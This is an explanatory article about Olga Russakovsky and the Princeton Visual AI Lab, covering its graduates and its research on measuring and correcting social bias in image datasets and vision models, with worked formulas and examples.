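# Olga Russakovsky's influence through her students and the Princeton Visual AI Lab

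## The Princeton Visual AI Lab and the researchers it trained

Olga Russakovsky is a computer scientist at Princeton University, where she directs the Princeton Visual AI Lab. She works on computer vision, the branch of artificial intelligence that deals with recognizing what is in images and video. She became known for her work on the ImageNet challenge, an annual contest in recognizing objects in photographs. Since about 2018, much of her work has been on social bias in vision systems. Four students have finished doctorates in her lab, and three of them wrote their theses on fairness or on testing AI with the people who use it.

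### From ImageNet to fairness

According to her curriculum vitae, Russakovsky earned a bachelor's degree in mathematics in 2007 and a doctorate in computer science in 2015, both from Stanford. She began graduate research under Andrew Ng and moved in 2010 to the lab of Fei-Fei Li, who supervised her thesis, "Scaling Up Object Detection." Li co-founded ImageNet, which Downey's (2023) profile for Princeton's alumni, *Olga Russakovsky*, describes as a database of more than 14 million annotated images.

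An image dataset of this kind is a collection of pictures with labels such as "strawberry" or "umbrella." People have to supply the labels, which is slow when there are thousands of possible objects. McIntosh (2018), in *Making Smart Machines Fair*, explains a shortcut that Russakovsky developed with Li and Jia Deng. With their system, annotators first say whether a picture contains any furniture. If it doesn't, they can skip the separate questions about chairs, desks and tables.

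The challenge turned the collection into a benchmark, a fixed set of data and scoring rules that researchers use to compare their models. Russakovsky and Deng share first authorship of the 2015 paper describing the challenge, and the paper had 48,232 citations by December 2024. Russakovsky also helped organize the challenge's workshops from 2013 to 2017. Both profiles credit her with a part in building ImageNet, but her own record shows more involvement in the challenge, which began in 2010, the year she joined Li's lab.

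Russakovsky came to Princeton in 2017 after two years as a postdoctoral fellow at Carnegie Mellon. The titles of her invited talks roughly show how her interests changed. Through 2015 she mostly spoke on "Scaling Up Object Detection." From February 2016 the usual title was "The Human Side of Computer Vision," and by June 2018 it was "Fairness in Computer Vision." McIntosh reports that in February 2018 she and her Princeton colleague Arvind Narayanan won a grant from the engineering school to study how to find and correct bias in vision systems.

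### How a classifier picks up the wrong clue

A classifier is a model that assigns labels to an image, such as "hat" or "no hat." Nobody writes down rules for what a hat looks like. The programmer supplies labeled examples, and a training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers until its answers fit them. In lecture slides, Russakovsky (2021), in *Fairness in visual recognition*, writes the quantity that training tries to make small as

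L = −Σ log P(yᵢ | xᵢ)

where xᵢ is a picture, yᵢ its correct label, and P the probability that the model gives to that label. A confident right answer adds almost nothing to the sum and a confident wrong one adds a lot. The formula makes no mention of hats. Any pattern of pixels that brings the total down will do.

In her example, most of the people wearing hats in the training pictures also wear glasses. Suppose 90 of 100 people with hats wear glasses, but only 10 of 100 people without hats do. A model that identified hat wearers only by their glasses would label 90 percent of the pictures correctly. On pictures where half of each group wears glasses, it would be right only half the time, and it would miss every hat wearer without glasses. The link between hats and glasses is a spurious correlation, a pattern in the training data that a model uses even though it isn't part of what the label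 means. When the test pictures come from the same source as the training pictures, as they often do, the model still scores 90 percent and the test doesn't reveal the fault.

Glasses are a fairly harmless attribute, but gender and skin color are protected attributes, which should not affect a model's prediction without good reason. In the abstract of a talk at Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, Russakovsky separates two problems. A model's predictions may depend on a protected attribute when they shouldn't, as in the hat example, or a system may make more mistakes on some groups of people than on others.

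The best-known case of unequal error rates is a 2018 MIT study of face-analysis programs from Microsoft, IBM and Megvii. Downey reports error rates of 21 to 35 percent for darker-skinned women and under 1 percent for lighter-skinned men, and attributes the gap to training collections with far more pictures of white men than of Black women. This is an example of dataset bias, a pattern in a collection of images that can mislead a model trained on it. Large collections can have this problem too. One of Russakovsky's slides, headed "Large scale ≠ fair representation," includes the example of the lack of geographic diversity in ImageNet, the collection on which she built her early career.

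### Four doctorates

The Princeton Visual AI Lab names four doctoral graduates among its alumni.

| Graduate | Year | Thesis | Present post |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zeyu Wang | 2022 | *Tackling Imperfections in Data for Building Real-World Computer Vision Systems* | Postdoctoral scholar, Stanford (last known post) |
| Vikram Ramaswamy | 2023 | *Tackling Bias within Computer Vision Models* | Teaching faculty, Princeton |
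| Angelina Wang | 2024 | *Operationalizing Responsible Machine Learning: From Equality Towards Equity* | Assistant professor, Cornell Tech |
| Sunnie S. Y. Kim | 2025 | *Advancing Responsible AI with Human-Centered Evaluation* | Senior researcher, Microsoft Research, New York |

The lab's list is out of date for two of them. It describes Angelina Wang as a postdoctoral scholar at Stanford who is about to move to Cornell Tech, but WIA Report's *Ten Women Professors Selected for New Academic Appointments* (2025) announced that she had joined the Cornell Tech faculty. It lists Kim at Apple, but she has since left for Microsoft, and Microsoft's *Sunnie S. Y. Kim* places her in the company's research group on fairness, accountability, transparency and ethics in AI. She already had ties there, since two of the five people on her thesis committee were Microsoft researchers (Princeton University,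 2025). Zeyu Wang took up his Stanford post after graduating in 2022 and may well have moved on.

Angelina Wang's thesis title refers to equality and equity. In much technical work on fairness, equality means treating every group alike. In a talk listed in Georgia Tech's *Upcoming Events* (2024), she argued that this is too narrow and that researchers should aim for equity, which takes account of the social circumstances in which groups differ.

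Ramaswamy is the former student of Russakovsky's who stayed at Princeton. According to his Princeton page, he teaches introductory courses in AI and machine learning and does research on fairness and on interpretability, the study of how a model reaches its outputs. He also supervises senior theses and teaches COS 429, the computer vision course that Russakovsky taught six times between 2017 and 2024.

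### Undergraduates, a reading group and a seminar

Much of the lab's training happens before graduate school. Princeton undergraduates can apply to do independent research or a senior thesis with the group, which lists 25 senior theses from 2018 to 2023 by title. Some of these students also co-wrote the lab's papers. Dora Zhao's 2021 thesis on racial bias in image captioning programs has the same title as a conference paper she published that year as first author, with Angelina Wang and Russakovsky. Also in 2021, Nicole Meister and Sharon Zhang worked with Kim to replicate another group's method for keeping a model from relying on an object's usual surroundings to recognize it. Meister and Zhao shared first authorship of a 2023 paper on gender in image datasets.

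All three went on to doctorates at Stanford, Zhang in 2021, Meister in 2022, and Zhao in 2023 after a master's degree at Princeton and time on Sony's AI ethics team. Two more of the 25 started doctorates elsewhere, Arjun Mani at Columbia and Berthy Feng at Caltech. All five had won Princeton prizes for their undergraduate research and would probably have found doctoral places whatever lab they had worked in. The lab's contribution is clearer in their research topics. Zhao, Meister and Zhang each wrote a thesis on bias or interpretability and published on the subject with doctoral students from the group.

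Narayanan and Russakovsky founded the Bias in AI reading group in the fall of 2017, and students have run it. Princeton University lists Haochen Li as organizer in 2018–19, Felix Yu in 2019–20 and Angelina Wang from 2020 to 2022. Wang was still the contact in September 2023, when CITP (2023) advertised a meeting at which anyone could present their own or other people's work. The group existed before Wang arrived, though people sometimes associate it with her. It evidently also drew in people who worked on other topics, since Yu's research in the lab was on recognizing activities in video and on navigation.

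Russakovsky also taught "Fairness in Visual Recognition," a seminar in which undergraduates carry out their own research projects, in fall 2020 and spring 2021. According to a copy of her curriculum vitae, Wang was the teaching assistant for the fall term.

### How much of the lab's work is about fairness

Judging by their titles, 12 of the 31 theses that the lab lists concern fairness, bias or explanations of models, a smaller share than the lab's reputation might suggest. These include three of the four doctoral theses, one of the two master's theses and eight of the 25 senior theses. The others cover topics such as human pose estimation, matching outfits, finding moments in video, and reconstructing the sound of a piano from silent footage. Princeton Engineering's *Empowering young AI researchers, and advancing robots’ powers of perception* describes another line of work on robots that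 find their way around an unfamiliar place by following a person's instructions.

Thesis titles are only a rough guide to who worked on bias, and counting by title probably misses some people. Zeyu Wang's thesis title mentions only "imperfections in data," but he was first author on the lab's 2020 comparison of methods for reducing bias.

The group's work seems to have shifted away from fairness, explanations and users' trust. Six of the 11 peer-reviewed papers from 2023 in Russakovsky's curriculum vitae deal with those topics, but only one of the six from 2024 does. Three of the other 2024 papers cover dataset distillation (compressing a training set into a much smaller one that still teaches a model most of what it needs), a benchmark for image generators, and a test of whether models detect images unlike those they trained on. These are small numbers, and Ramaswamy and Angelina Wang, who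 had written many of the fairness papers, left the group as doctoral students in 2023 and 2024. Among the current students, Yang studies how to evaluate and control generative models that handle both images and text. That work is arguably close to interpretability, though not fairness research in the earlier sense.

### AI4ALL and the case for a more diverse field

AI4ALL, Russakovsky's best-known teaching project outside the university, began in 2015 as a two-week summer camp at Stanford, where she and Li ran AI lessons for girls about to start their second year of high school. They turned it into a nonprofit in 2017 with Rick Sommer, also of Stanford, and Russakovsky has chaired its board since February 2024. It had partnered with 16 universities by early 2021, and Downey counted 11 chapters in the summer of 2023.

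The Princeton camp, which she co-founded in 2018, takes students about to enter eleventh grade from groups that are underrepresented in the field. It mixes programming with policy. Campers have built systems to spot melanoma in pictures of skin, and they have debated whether uploading a photo to Flickr means agreeing to let a company train a model on it. There is less evidence of what the camps achieve. McIntosh cites a survey after the first camp in which about 90 percent of the girls felt they had a mentor or role model in computer science. That is encouraging, but the survey question covered only how they felt just after the camp, not how many went on to work in AI.

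Her reasons for the effort are partly personal. She was the only woman among the doctoral students in her first Stanford lab, and she was close to giving up computer science when she moved to Li's lab. Li became the role model she had lacked. Russakovsky told Downey that people who see nobody like themselves in a job have no roadmap for getting there. On her page, she writes of a "diversity crisis in computer science" and cites research by Sarah-Jane Leslie and colleagues, who found that fields attract fewer women and minorities when people believe that success takes innate brilliance. Russakovsky thinks this belief is false and that people can learn almost any skill with the right practice.

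She also argues that a more varied group of people would build better AI systems. "Diversity brings better outcomes," she told McIntosh, reasoning that people's own biases shape the questions they ask about AI. This is harder to establish. McIntosh's example is the Google photo application that labeled a picture of a Black couple as gorillas in 2015, when African Americans made up 2 percent of the company's employees. Some experts said that a more inclusive team would probably have prevented it. That's plausible, but nobody can rerun the case with a different team, and the successes of AI4ALL's alumni, which Russakovsky offers as proof, are hand-picked examples. The argument for opening the field to more people doesn't depend on whether its products improve. She and Narayanan also both considered a diverse workforce insufficient, and the first step they planned with their 2018 grant was to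 measure the bias in the standard datasets.

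## Measuring bias in image datasets and models

One of those datasets was ImageNet. In *Towards Fairer Datasets*, Yang, Qinami and colleagues (2019) reviewed the 2,832 categories for people in the full collection. The team included Li, Deng and Russakovsky, who were reviewing a dataset they had helped make. The category names came from WordNet, a twentieth-century database of English nouns, and some were slurs.

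Each category had to pass two tests. First, twelve graduate students flagged labels that were offensive in themselves or, like "orphan" and "Zen Buddhist," could cause offense when applied to a stranger's photograph. That removed 1,593 categories. Paid online workers then rated the other 1,239 from 1 to 5 by how easily each brought a picture to mind, and only 158 averaged 4 or more. The second test was needed because a photograph doesn't show whether someone is a philanthropist or a Bahamian. A search engine asked for Bahamians will return people in traditional costume, and a model trained on those pictures will learn to associate the label with the costume. The team recommended training only on the 158 categories, which held about 134,000 of the 1.18 million pictures of people.

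The Art Newspaper (2019) reported that ImageNet published its statement on the problem five days after the opening of *Training Humans*, an exhibition by the researcher Crawford and the artist Paglen. They had drawn attention to labels such as "failure, loser" on a picture of a child in sunglasses. The exhibition may have hurried the announcement, but this much annotation could not have been done in five days.

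In *The Nine Lives of ImageNet*, Luccioni and Crawford (2024) criticized the cleaned version, released in 2021. They found that "rapper" contained only Black men and that 25,593 pictures from deleted categories remained under other labels. Nobody had asked the people in the pictures for consent. Luccioni and Crawford also objected to labels such as "daughter," which describe a relationship no photograph can show. Yang and his co-authors had noticed this problem too, since "daughter" scored a perfect 5. And because the students had judged labels rather than pictures, their test couldn't catch pornographic images filed under a harmless word like "model."

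Perhaps more damaging, Luccioni and Crawford found that the developers of only one of the 65 models they checked in a popular library of pretrained vision models had used the cleaned version, although 20 of the models dated from after its release.

### REVISE: looking for patterns before training

Angelina Wang and eight co-authors, including Narayanan, built a tool for finding unsuspected faults in image datasets, whereas filtering by hand suits faults people already suspect. As *REVISE* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2020) describes it, the user supplies images with whatever annotations exist, such as object names, gender labels or locations. The tool runs on the user's own computer and calculates statistics about objects, people and geography, then points out unusual patterns and suggests ways to even them out.

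The object statistics cover how often each object appears, how large it is, and what surrounds it. One test sorts the objects in a collection into five equal groups by the share of the picture they fill. In COCO, a standard collection of everyday scenes, 77 percent of airplanes fell into the group of largest objects, compared with the 20 percent an even spread would give. Photographers had mostly photographed planes close up, on the ground. A model trained on these pictures might well miss a small plane in the sky. REVISE therefore suggests searching for more pictures with terms such as "airplane and surfboard," because planes photographed with surfboards tend to be far away.

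For people, the tool compares how prominently different groups appear and what they appear with. Men in COCO filled 27 percent of the picture on average, and women 14 percent. The tool also estimates whether a person is using an object or merely near it, from the formula

distance = d / √(area of person × area of object)

where d is the gap between their centers in the picture. Dividing by the areas corrects for how far away the camera was. In OpenImages, another large collection, men and women appeared with organs (the musical kind) about equally often, but the men were closer and were usually playing. A simple count would have missed this. The measure is rough, though: on six kinds of object that the team checked by hand, it separated use from mere presence with an accuracy of 67 to 88 percent.

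The team also looked at people whose gender annotators could hardly have seen, because the person covered fewer than 1,000 pixels or face-detection software found no face. Annotators had labeled 69 percent of these people male in OpenImages and 77 percent in COCO. Wang and colleagues concluded that annotators treat male as the default. That may be right, but *Directional Bias Amplification* (Wang and Russakovsky, 2021) reports that COCO has about two and a half times as many men as women. If the people who were hard to see resembled the rest of COCO, about 71 percent of them were men, and guessing explains only the other six percentage points or so. The case for deleting such labels doesn't depend on the exact share, because the annotators had no good grounds for them.

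The other well-known figure comes from the geographic statistics for YFCC100m, a collection of Flickr photographs from 196 countries. The team used the language and content of the captions and tags to estimate whether a local or a visitor had taken each picture. For about 47 percent of the countries, most of the pictures came from visitors, and the evidence for this is decent. The worry is that tourists photograph a stereotype of the place, but the team looked for differences in appearance between the locals' pictures and the tourists' and found nothing notable.

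REVISE leaves users to decide which patterns matter. The tag "mosque" was 30 times as common in pictures from Iran as in pictures from elsewhere, which may simply reflect how many mosques Iran has. Gender patterns are harder to judge. If most people who do a certain job in a country are men, a dataset can match that proportion or show men and women equally, and Wang and colleagues say openly that statistics can't determine which is better.

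### GELDA and the shortage of annotations

The tool's main practical limit is that it can't compare groups that nobody has labeled. REVISE uses other models to recognize scenes and languages, but it relies on existing annotations for gender, skin tone and most objects. Missing labels can therefore hide a serious problem. *Representation Bias in Data* (Shahbazi, Lin and colleagues, 2021) points out that a system may perform well overall and still fail for parts of the population that its data underrepresents.

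In *GELDA*, Kabra, Lewis and Balakrishnan (2023) tried to avoid this problem with a tool they describe as inspired by REVISE. The user types a short description of the collection, such as "a photo of a bird." A language model, GPT-3.5 in their tests, proposes ten kinds of attribute with five examples of each, such as "habitat" with "forest" and "wetland," and classifies each kind by whether it refers to objects. The tool then labels objects with a detector, and qualities of the whole picture, such as style, with a model that scores how well an image matches a phrase. The user can count these labels as REVISE would, without anyone having labeled the images by hand.

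This turned up patterns outside the original annotations, such as luxury cars appearing less often in parking lots than other cars did. But the labels were fairly unreliable. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the image-matching model averaged between 0.70 and 0.78 on three collections, and the detector between 0.65 and 0.71. Kabra and colleagues recommended using GELDA to supplement human annotation, not replace it. They also expected trouble with complicated scenes such as those in COCO, and much of the earlier work with REVISE was on such scenes. Those results are from 2023, and the models available for such a tool today are far stronger.

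### Directional bias amplification

A model trained on a skewed dataset may reproduce the skew, weaken it or exaggerate it. Researchers call the last of these bias amplification. In 2017 Jieyu Zhao (not the lab's Dora Zhao) and colleagues proposed a way to measure it. For each label, their metric identifies any group that makes up more than an equal share of the pictures (more than half if there are two groups), then checks whether that group's share is even larger in the model's predictions.

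Wang and Russakovsky thought this metric could go wrong in several ways and proposed another:

BiasAmp→ = 1/(|A| × |T|) × Σ [ yₐₜ Δₐₜ + (1 − yₐₜ)(−Δₐₜ) ]

- A is the set of groups, such as women and men, and T is the set of labels, such as "oven" and "keyboard." |A| and |T| are the numbers of groups and labels, and the sum runs over every pair of a group a and a label t.
- Aₐ = 1 means that the picture shows someone from group a, and Tₜ = 1 means that label t is correct for it. A hat, as in T̂ₜ, marks a model's prediction.
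- yₐₜ is 1 if P(Aₐ = 1, Tₜ = 1) > P(Aₐ = 1) × P(Tₜ = 1), which means that the group and the label occur together more often than they would by chance. Otherwise it is 0.
- Δₐₜ is the change that the model introduces. If the question is how the group affects the predicted label (A→T), Δₐₜ = P(T̂ₜ = 1 | Aₐ = 1) − P(Tₜ = 1 | Aₐ = 1). If it is how the label affects the predicted group (T→A), Δₐₜ = P(Âₐ = 1 | Tₜ = 1) − P(Aₐ = 1 | Tₜ = 1).

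The minus sign applies to pairs that occur together less often than chance. If the model makes such a pair even rarer, that also counts as amplification.

Their paper includes a small example in which the two metrics disagree about whether there is any amplification at all.

| | Label truly absent | Label truly present | Model's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 60 | 30 | Absent for all 90 |
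| Group 2 | 10 | 20 | Present for all 30 |

The label applies to a third of group 1 and two thirds of group 2, and the model plainly amplifies this difference by predicting the label for none of group 1 and all of group 2. But group 1 is three times as large, so it contains 30 of the 50 cases where the label applies, and the older metric therefore treats the label as associated with group 1. None of the 30 cases that the model calls positive are from that group, so the score is 0/30 − 30/50 = −0.6, which would mean that the model had reduced the bias.

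The new metric first compares each pair with chance. Group 1 and the label occur together in 30 of 120 cases, or 0.25, below the 0.31 expected by chance, so y is 0. The model lowers the group's rate from 1/3 to 0, and the minus sign turns this drop into +1/3. Group 2 and the label occur together more often than chance, so y is 1, and the rate rises from 2/3 to 1, which adds another 1/3. The average is +0.33. The T→A score is 0 because the model in this example always predicts the group correctly.

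The same thing happened with real data. Men appeared in 56 percent of COCO's oven pictures, so the older metric linked ovens with men, even though men were less common in those pictures than in COCO as a whole. The model underpredicted men with ovens, and the metric counted this as a reduction in bias.

Separating the two directions also helps to locate a fault. Zhao's team had reported that a model strengthened the link between men and keyboards from 70 to 83 percent. Wang and Russakovsky found that the model predicted too few keyboards in pictures of men, but predicted "man" too often when there was a keyboard. Fixing this would require work on the gender predictor, and retraining the keyboard detector would not help.

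They then asked why a system should predict gender at all. If it doesn't, T→A amplification disappears. For captions, they suggested writing "person," and gave examples in which a captioning model designed to get gender words right had begun to add stereotyped objects instead.

### Thresholds and error bars

A classifier usually produces a score, and a threshold decides which scores count as "man." The model Zhao's team studied predicted men in 75.6 percent of pictures, but men appeared in only 71.2 percent. Wang and Russakovsky moved the threshold until the model predicted men about as often as they occurred. This cut the older amplification score on COCO from 0.040 to 0.001. The correction method Zhao's team developed lowered it only to 0.021.

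Most of the measured amplification came from a general tendency to predict "man" too often. This was still a fault that affected women, but it was much easier to fix than the original result suggested.

Chance is another problem, because two training runs that differ only in their random starting values can be equally accurate but differ considerably in bias. Wang and Russakovsky trained three network designs five times each on pictures of faces. Accuracy ranked the designs consistently, but the ranges for bias overlapped so much that they couldn't call any design fairer than another. They then surveyed 48 recent fairness papers and found that 25 gave results without error bars. Without them, readers can't tell whether a reported improvement is due to chance, which seems to me a more serious problem for the field than any flaw in the formula.

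### Labels that are themselves unjust

A model that reproduces its labels exactly has a bias amplification score of zero. That score is reasonable when the labels record whether a picture contains an oven, but not when they record an injustice.

The standard example is COMPAS, a program that estimates how likely a defendant is to commit another crime. Labels for this kind of prediction usually come from arrest records. Suppose 30 of every 100 people in each of two groups reoffend, but the police arrest all 30 in the first group and only 15 in the second. A model that marks 30 percent of the first group and 15 percent of the second as high risk has a bias amplification score of 0, even though it reproduces the full effect of the unequal policing.

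Wang and Russakovsky calculated the amplification score for COMPAS on two racial groups and found it close to zero at almost every threshold. Yet at all realistic thresholds, the groups differed greatly in false positives, the people marked as high risk who did not reoffend. They warned against using a low amplification score as evidence that a risk model is fair, and added that whether a person will reoffend isn't fixed, unlike whether a picture contains an oven.

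In an early step toward Wang's later work, the researchers also tested a language model by having it fill in pronouns and occupations, a task with no correct label. The T→A score was 0.137 when measured against an even split between "he" and "she," but −0.125 when the same outputs were measured against American employment figures for 2016. Whether the model amplified bias therefore depended on the baseline the researchers chose.

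### Extensions and criticisms

The metric is well known in the field. *Fairness and Bias Mitigation in Computer Vision*, a survey by Dehdashtian, He and colleagues (2024), includes it as a refinement of the 2017 version. But a mention in a survey is weak evidence of use, and the papers that modify the metric show more about what other researchers needed from it.

Dora Zhao extended the measurement of bias amplification to combinations of labels in *Men Also Do Laundry* (2022). A model might treat "bowl" and "oven" fairly individually but still exaggerate the link between women and pictures containing both. On every dataset in the study, amplification for combinations of two or more labels was at least as large as when single labels were included. Averages of absolute values were much higher than ordinary averages because increases and decreases no longer canceled out. Later critics objected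 that absolute values don't show whether the model made a bias stronger or weaker.

*DPA* (2024) addresses a different problem. Some metrics that count how often groups and labels occur together fail on balanced datasets, even though balancing is a common way of trying to remove bias. The 2021 formula shows how this can happen. If a label applies to half of each of two groups, and a model predicts it for 70 percent of one and 30 percent of the other, neither group is linked to the label in the data. So y is 0 for both, and the changes of +0.2 and −0.2 cancel to a score of 0. The paper proposes measuring how well a second model can predict the group from the label, or the label from the group, and whether the first model's predictions make that easier.

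Bias is harder to measure in captions. Nair, Tokas and Kerner (2025), in *A Woman with a Knife or A Knife with a Woman?*, point out that a metric that only checks for a gender and an object treats "He has a ball" and "He does not have a ball" the same. Their metric hides the gender words in a caption and trains a model to guess the gender from the rest. If the model guesses more accurately from machine-written captions than from human ones, the captioning model has amplified the bias. The metric keeps the 2021 paper's distinction between the two directions.

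In one test, they balanced men and women across objects but not across verbs, so that, for example, more men were lying on beds and more women were sitting on them. As the imbalance in verbs grew, the 2021 metric continued to show no bias, while the bias measure underlying their own metric rose from 0.64 to 0.89. This is a fair demonstration, though the test put the bias only in the verbs, which a metric given only object labels couldn't detect.

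Another of their tests is less convincing. They covered up more and more of the people in the pictures, which should make a captioning model rely more on objects to guess gender or race. They conclude that only their metric captured this increase, but in their results the 2021 score also rose, from 0.41 to 1.08 for gender and from −0.96 to 0.74 for race (all multiplied by 100), although it didn't change at the first step for race.

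### Vision-language models

*From Global to Local* (2025) also applies the directional metric, this time to systems that answer questions about images. The paper studies how bias carries over from CLIP, a model that matches pictures with text. It treats each answer as a label and leaves out yes-or-no answers, numbers and anything outside the 50 most common answers. This makes the task a classification problem much like the one in 2021, but it excludes most of the answers such a system can give.

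Newer models pose a deeper difficulty because measuring amplification, which means a change from the training data, requires knowing what that data was. Three of the 13 captioning models that Nair and colleagues studied, including LLaVA, hadn't been trained on COCO's captions. They could still calculate a score for these models, but they acknowledged that it measured only a difference from COCO, not bias amplification.

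More recent work can avoid the problem by comparing error rates, which requires correct labels for the test pictures but no knowledge of the training data. In *Gender Bias in Vision-Language In-Context Learning*, Xiang, Nakashima and Garcia (2026) tested six vision-language models and measured bias as the error rate on pictures of men minus the error rate on pictures of women. They studied what happens when a user shows a model a few worked examples before asking a question. Examples showing only women generally pushed models toward more errors on men, and examples showing only men did the reverse.

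In the most striking case, the model MiniCPM had to choose "his" or "her" for a person at work. Without examples, its error gap was 27.5 points in favor of men, but after eight examples showing women, it was 27.2 points in favor of women. That test had only 138 pictures, and the effects on captions were much smaller. Captions that avoided gendered words counted as correct, so a model could do well by writing "person," as Wang and Russakovsky had suggested five years earlier.

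## Correcting biased models and testing explanations of them

By 2019 researchers had proposed several ways to stop a classifier from relying on a spurious correlation, but they had tested them on different data under different conditions, so nobody could say which worked best. Zeyu Wang led a direct comparison, *Towards Fairness in Visual Recognition* (Wang, Qinami and colleagues, 2019), using a benchmark in which color stands in for a protected attribute such as gender.

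### Color as a stand-in for gender

The team began with CIFAR-10, a standard dataset with 5,000 small training pictures of each of ten kinds of object. They converted some pictures to grayscale so that five of the classes were 95 percent color and the other five were 95 percent grayscale. They then tested models on every test picture in both color and grayscale. Whether a picture is in color doesn't help identify the object in this test, so a model that relies on it loses accuracy.

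An ordinary network trained on the skewed collection recognized 89.0 percent of the color test pictures. A network trained only on grayscale pictures recognized 93.0 percent of them. The skewed collection contained more information, but the first network did worse because it had learned to use color to identify the object.

| Method | How it works | Accuracy, both tests (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | No correction | 88.5 |
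| Oversampling | Repeats the rare pictures more often during training | 89.1 |
| Adversarial training (two versions) | Penalizes features that reveal whether a picture is in color | 83.8 and 84.1 |
| Jieyu Zhao's correction | Adjusts the predictions to fit a chosen distribution | 88.6 |
| One classifier with 20 labels | Learns "color cat" and "gray cat" separately, then corrects for how common each was | 90.3 |
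| Separate classifiers, summed scores | Trains one classifier on color and one on grayscale, then adds their scores | 92.0 |

Adversarial training did worse than no correction at all. This method trains a second model to predict from the network's internal features whether a picture was in color, and trains the network to make those predictions fail. The aim is to prevent bias by removing the information from the network's features. But useful features often reveal the protected attribute too. Zeyu Wang and colleagues give the example of a bank assessing a loan applicant who has worked as a nurse. The bank needs to know about that job, even though it suggests that the applicant is a woman. The team also trained a network on color pictures alone, so there was no correlation to learn. A simple classifier could still use the network's features to tell color from grayscale with 82 percent accuracy.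 A network forced to discard that information probably also loses some of what it needs to recognize objects.

In the winning method, a single network extracts features from all the pictures and passes them to two classifiers. One learns only from color pictures and the other only from grayscale ones, so neither can use color as a clue. For a new picture x, the prediction is the class y with the largest value of

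s(y, color, x) + s(y, grayscale, x)

where s is the score that each classifier gives to the class. The addition matters, because using only the classifier that matched the picture gave 88.9 percent. The likely reason is that the color classifier had seen 4,750 pictures of each mostly-color class but only 250 of each of the others, and so favored the common ones. The grayscale classifier had the opposite preference, and adding the scores cancels much of both.

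The result carried over only partly to real faces. On CelebA, a collection of about 200,000 celebrity photographs labeled with attributes such as "smiling," the team scored models by average precision, which measures how well a model ranks pictures with an attribute above pictures without it, and weighted men and women equally. Separate classifiers raised the score from 74.7 to 76.3, and adversarial training lowered it to 71.9. Plain oversampling scored higher than either, at 77.6. The abstract's claim that separate classifiers outperform all other methods therefore holds for the color test but not for CelebA. Oversampling works well when the groups look fairly similar and there are enough rare cases that the model doesn't just memorize them. Separate classifiers helped most where the skew was worst, and they improved every attribute for which at least 80 percent of the positive examples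 came from one gender.

Mazumder, Singh and Namboodiri (2021), in *Fair Visual Recognition in Limited Data Regime using Self-Supervision and Self-Distillation*, repeated the color test with only 5 percent of the training pictures. On color test pictures, separate classifiers scored 59.3 percent, 6.3 points below a network trained on grayscale alone. With the full data, that gap had been 0.6 points. They concluded that such methods become much less effective when data are scarce. This holds for the single classifier with 20 labels, which barely improved on ordinary training (41.5 percent against 41.0). But separate classifiers beat ordinary training by 18 points, compared with 3.4 on the full data. They left more bias uncorrected than they had with the full data because there was far more to correct. Adding two general techniques for learning better features from few pictures raised their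 score to 66.4 percent.

### Balancing a dataset with generated faces

In *Fair Attribute Classification through Latent Space De-biasing* (2020), Ramaswamy, Kim and Russakovsky changed the training data instead of the classifier. In their running example, the hats and glasses from Russakovsky's slides, they added pictures of people with hats but no glasses, and of people with glasses but no hats.

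They made these pictures with a generative adversarial network (GAN), which turns a list of 512 numbers into a realistic face. Because the GAN learned from skewed photographs, changing the numbers in the direction that adds glasses tends to add a hat as well. The team therefore needed a direction that would change the glasses without affecting the hat.

They generated 10,000 faces, used ordinary classifiers to label them, and fitted a flat boundary for each attribute in the space of possible lists. A list's score for an attribute is its distance from that boundary, positive on one side and negative on the other. For a list z, they then calculated a partner z′ with the same hat score and the opposite glasses score:

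z′ = z − 2 × [(p·z + b) / (1 − (p·t)²)] × [p − (p·t)t]

- p and t are directions of length 1, in which the scores for the protected attribute (glasses) and the target label (hat) rise fastest. The dot multiplies two lists entry by entry and adds the results, so p·t measures how far the two directions overlap.
- p·z + b is the glasses score of the original face, where b fixes the position of the boundary. The factor 2 carries the list to the boundary and the same distance beyond it.
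- p − (p·t)t is the glasses direction with its hat component removed. Moving along it leaves the hat score unchanged.
- 1 − (p·t)² corrects the length of the step, since the glasses score changes more slowly along this reduced direction.

An example with two numbers instead of 512 shows the effect. Let the hat direction be t = (1, 0), the glasses direction p = (0.6, 0.8) and the starting point z = (1, 1), with both boundaries passing through zero. The hat score is 1 and the glasses score is 1.4. Moving straight along p until the glasses score is −1.4 gives (−0.68, −1.24), which lowers the hat score to −0.68 and so removes the hat too. The equation instead gives (1, −2.5), which has the same glasses score of −1.4 but keeps the hat score at 1. The step grows without limit as p and t come closer together, because the method can't separate two attributes that the GAN represents with the same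 direction.

The team added 160,000 such pairs to CelebA's 162,770 training photographs, now with gender as the protected attribute. For the 14 attributes that annotators seemed to label alike for men and women, average precision fell slightly, from 83.9 to 83.0. The gap between men and women in the share of true cases the model missed fell from 16.7 to 13.9 points. Each of those two figures has a margin of error of about 5 points, so they are weak evidence alone, but the average results on all three fairness measures improved for every group of attributes. When the team added generated faces without their altered partners, fairness was worse than with no added faces, so the gain came from the balancing and not from the extra pictures.

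Some labels in CelebA were inconsistent between men and women. Men labeled "young" often looked older than women without the label. For such attributes, the team got better results by fitting separate target boundaries for men and women, which cut the difference in missed cases from 21.4 to 17.2 points on the validation images.

Ramaswamy and colleagues also compared their method with Zeyu Wang's separate classifiers. Their method had a smaller difference in missed cases at low or moderate skew (6.0 points against 7.0), but a clearly larger one at high skew (23.9 against 14.9), where a correction matters most. Its practical advantage over earlier GAN methods is that a single generator works for every attribute. In *Through a fair looking-glass* (2022), Rajabi, Yazdani-Jahromi and colleagues at the University of Central Florida used it as a baseline and adopted its grouping of the CelebA attributes.

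### GeoDE: paying people to take photographs

A generator trained on existing photographs is unlikely to produce a kind of stove that none of them shows. For *GeoDE* (Ramaswamy, Lin and colleagues, 2023), Ramaswamy turned from synthetic pictures to new photographs. The team paid more than 4,500 people, through the company Appen, to photograph everyday objects. The dataset has 61,940 pictures in 40 classes, spread roughly evenly over Africa, the Americas, East Asia, Southeast Asia, West Asia and Europe. The photographers gave permission for their pictures to be used in machine learning, and the pictures show no identifiable people. This avoids the consent problem that critics had raised about ImageNet.

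The team tested the picture-and-text model CLIP and a classifier trained on ImageNet pictures. Both did best on Europe, where CLIP scored 85.8 percent and the ImageNet classifier 69.9 percent, and worst on Africa, where they scored 78.7 and 62.7 percent. Scores for particular objects varied much more by region. CLIP recognized 95 percent of stoves from the Americas but 67 percent of those from East Asia.

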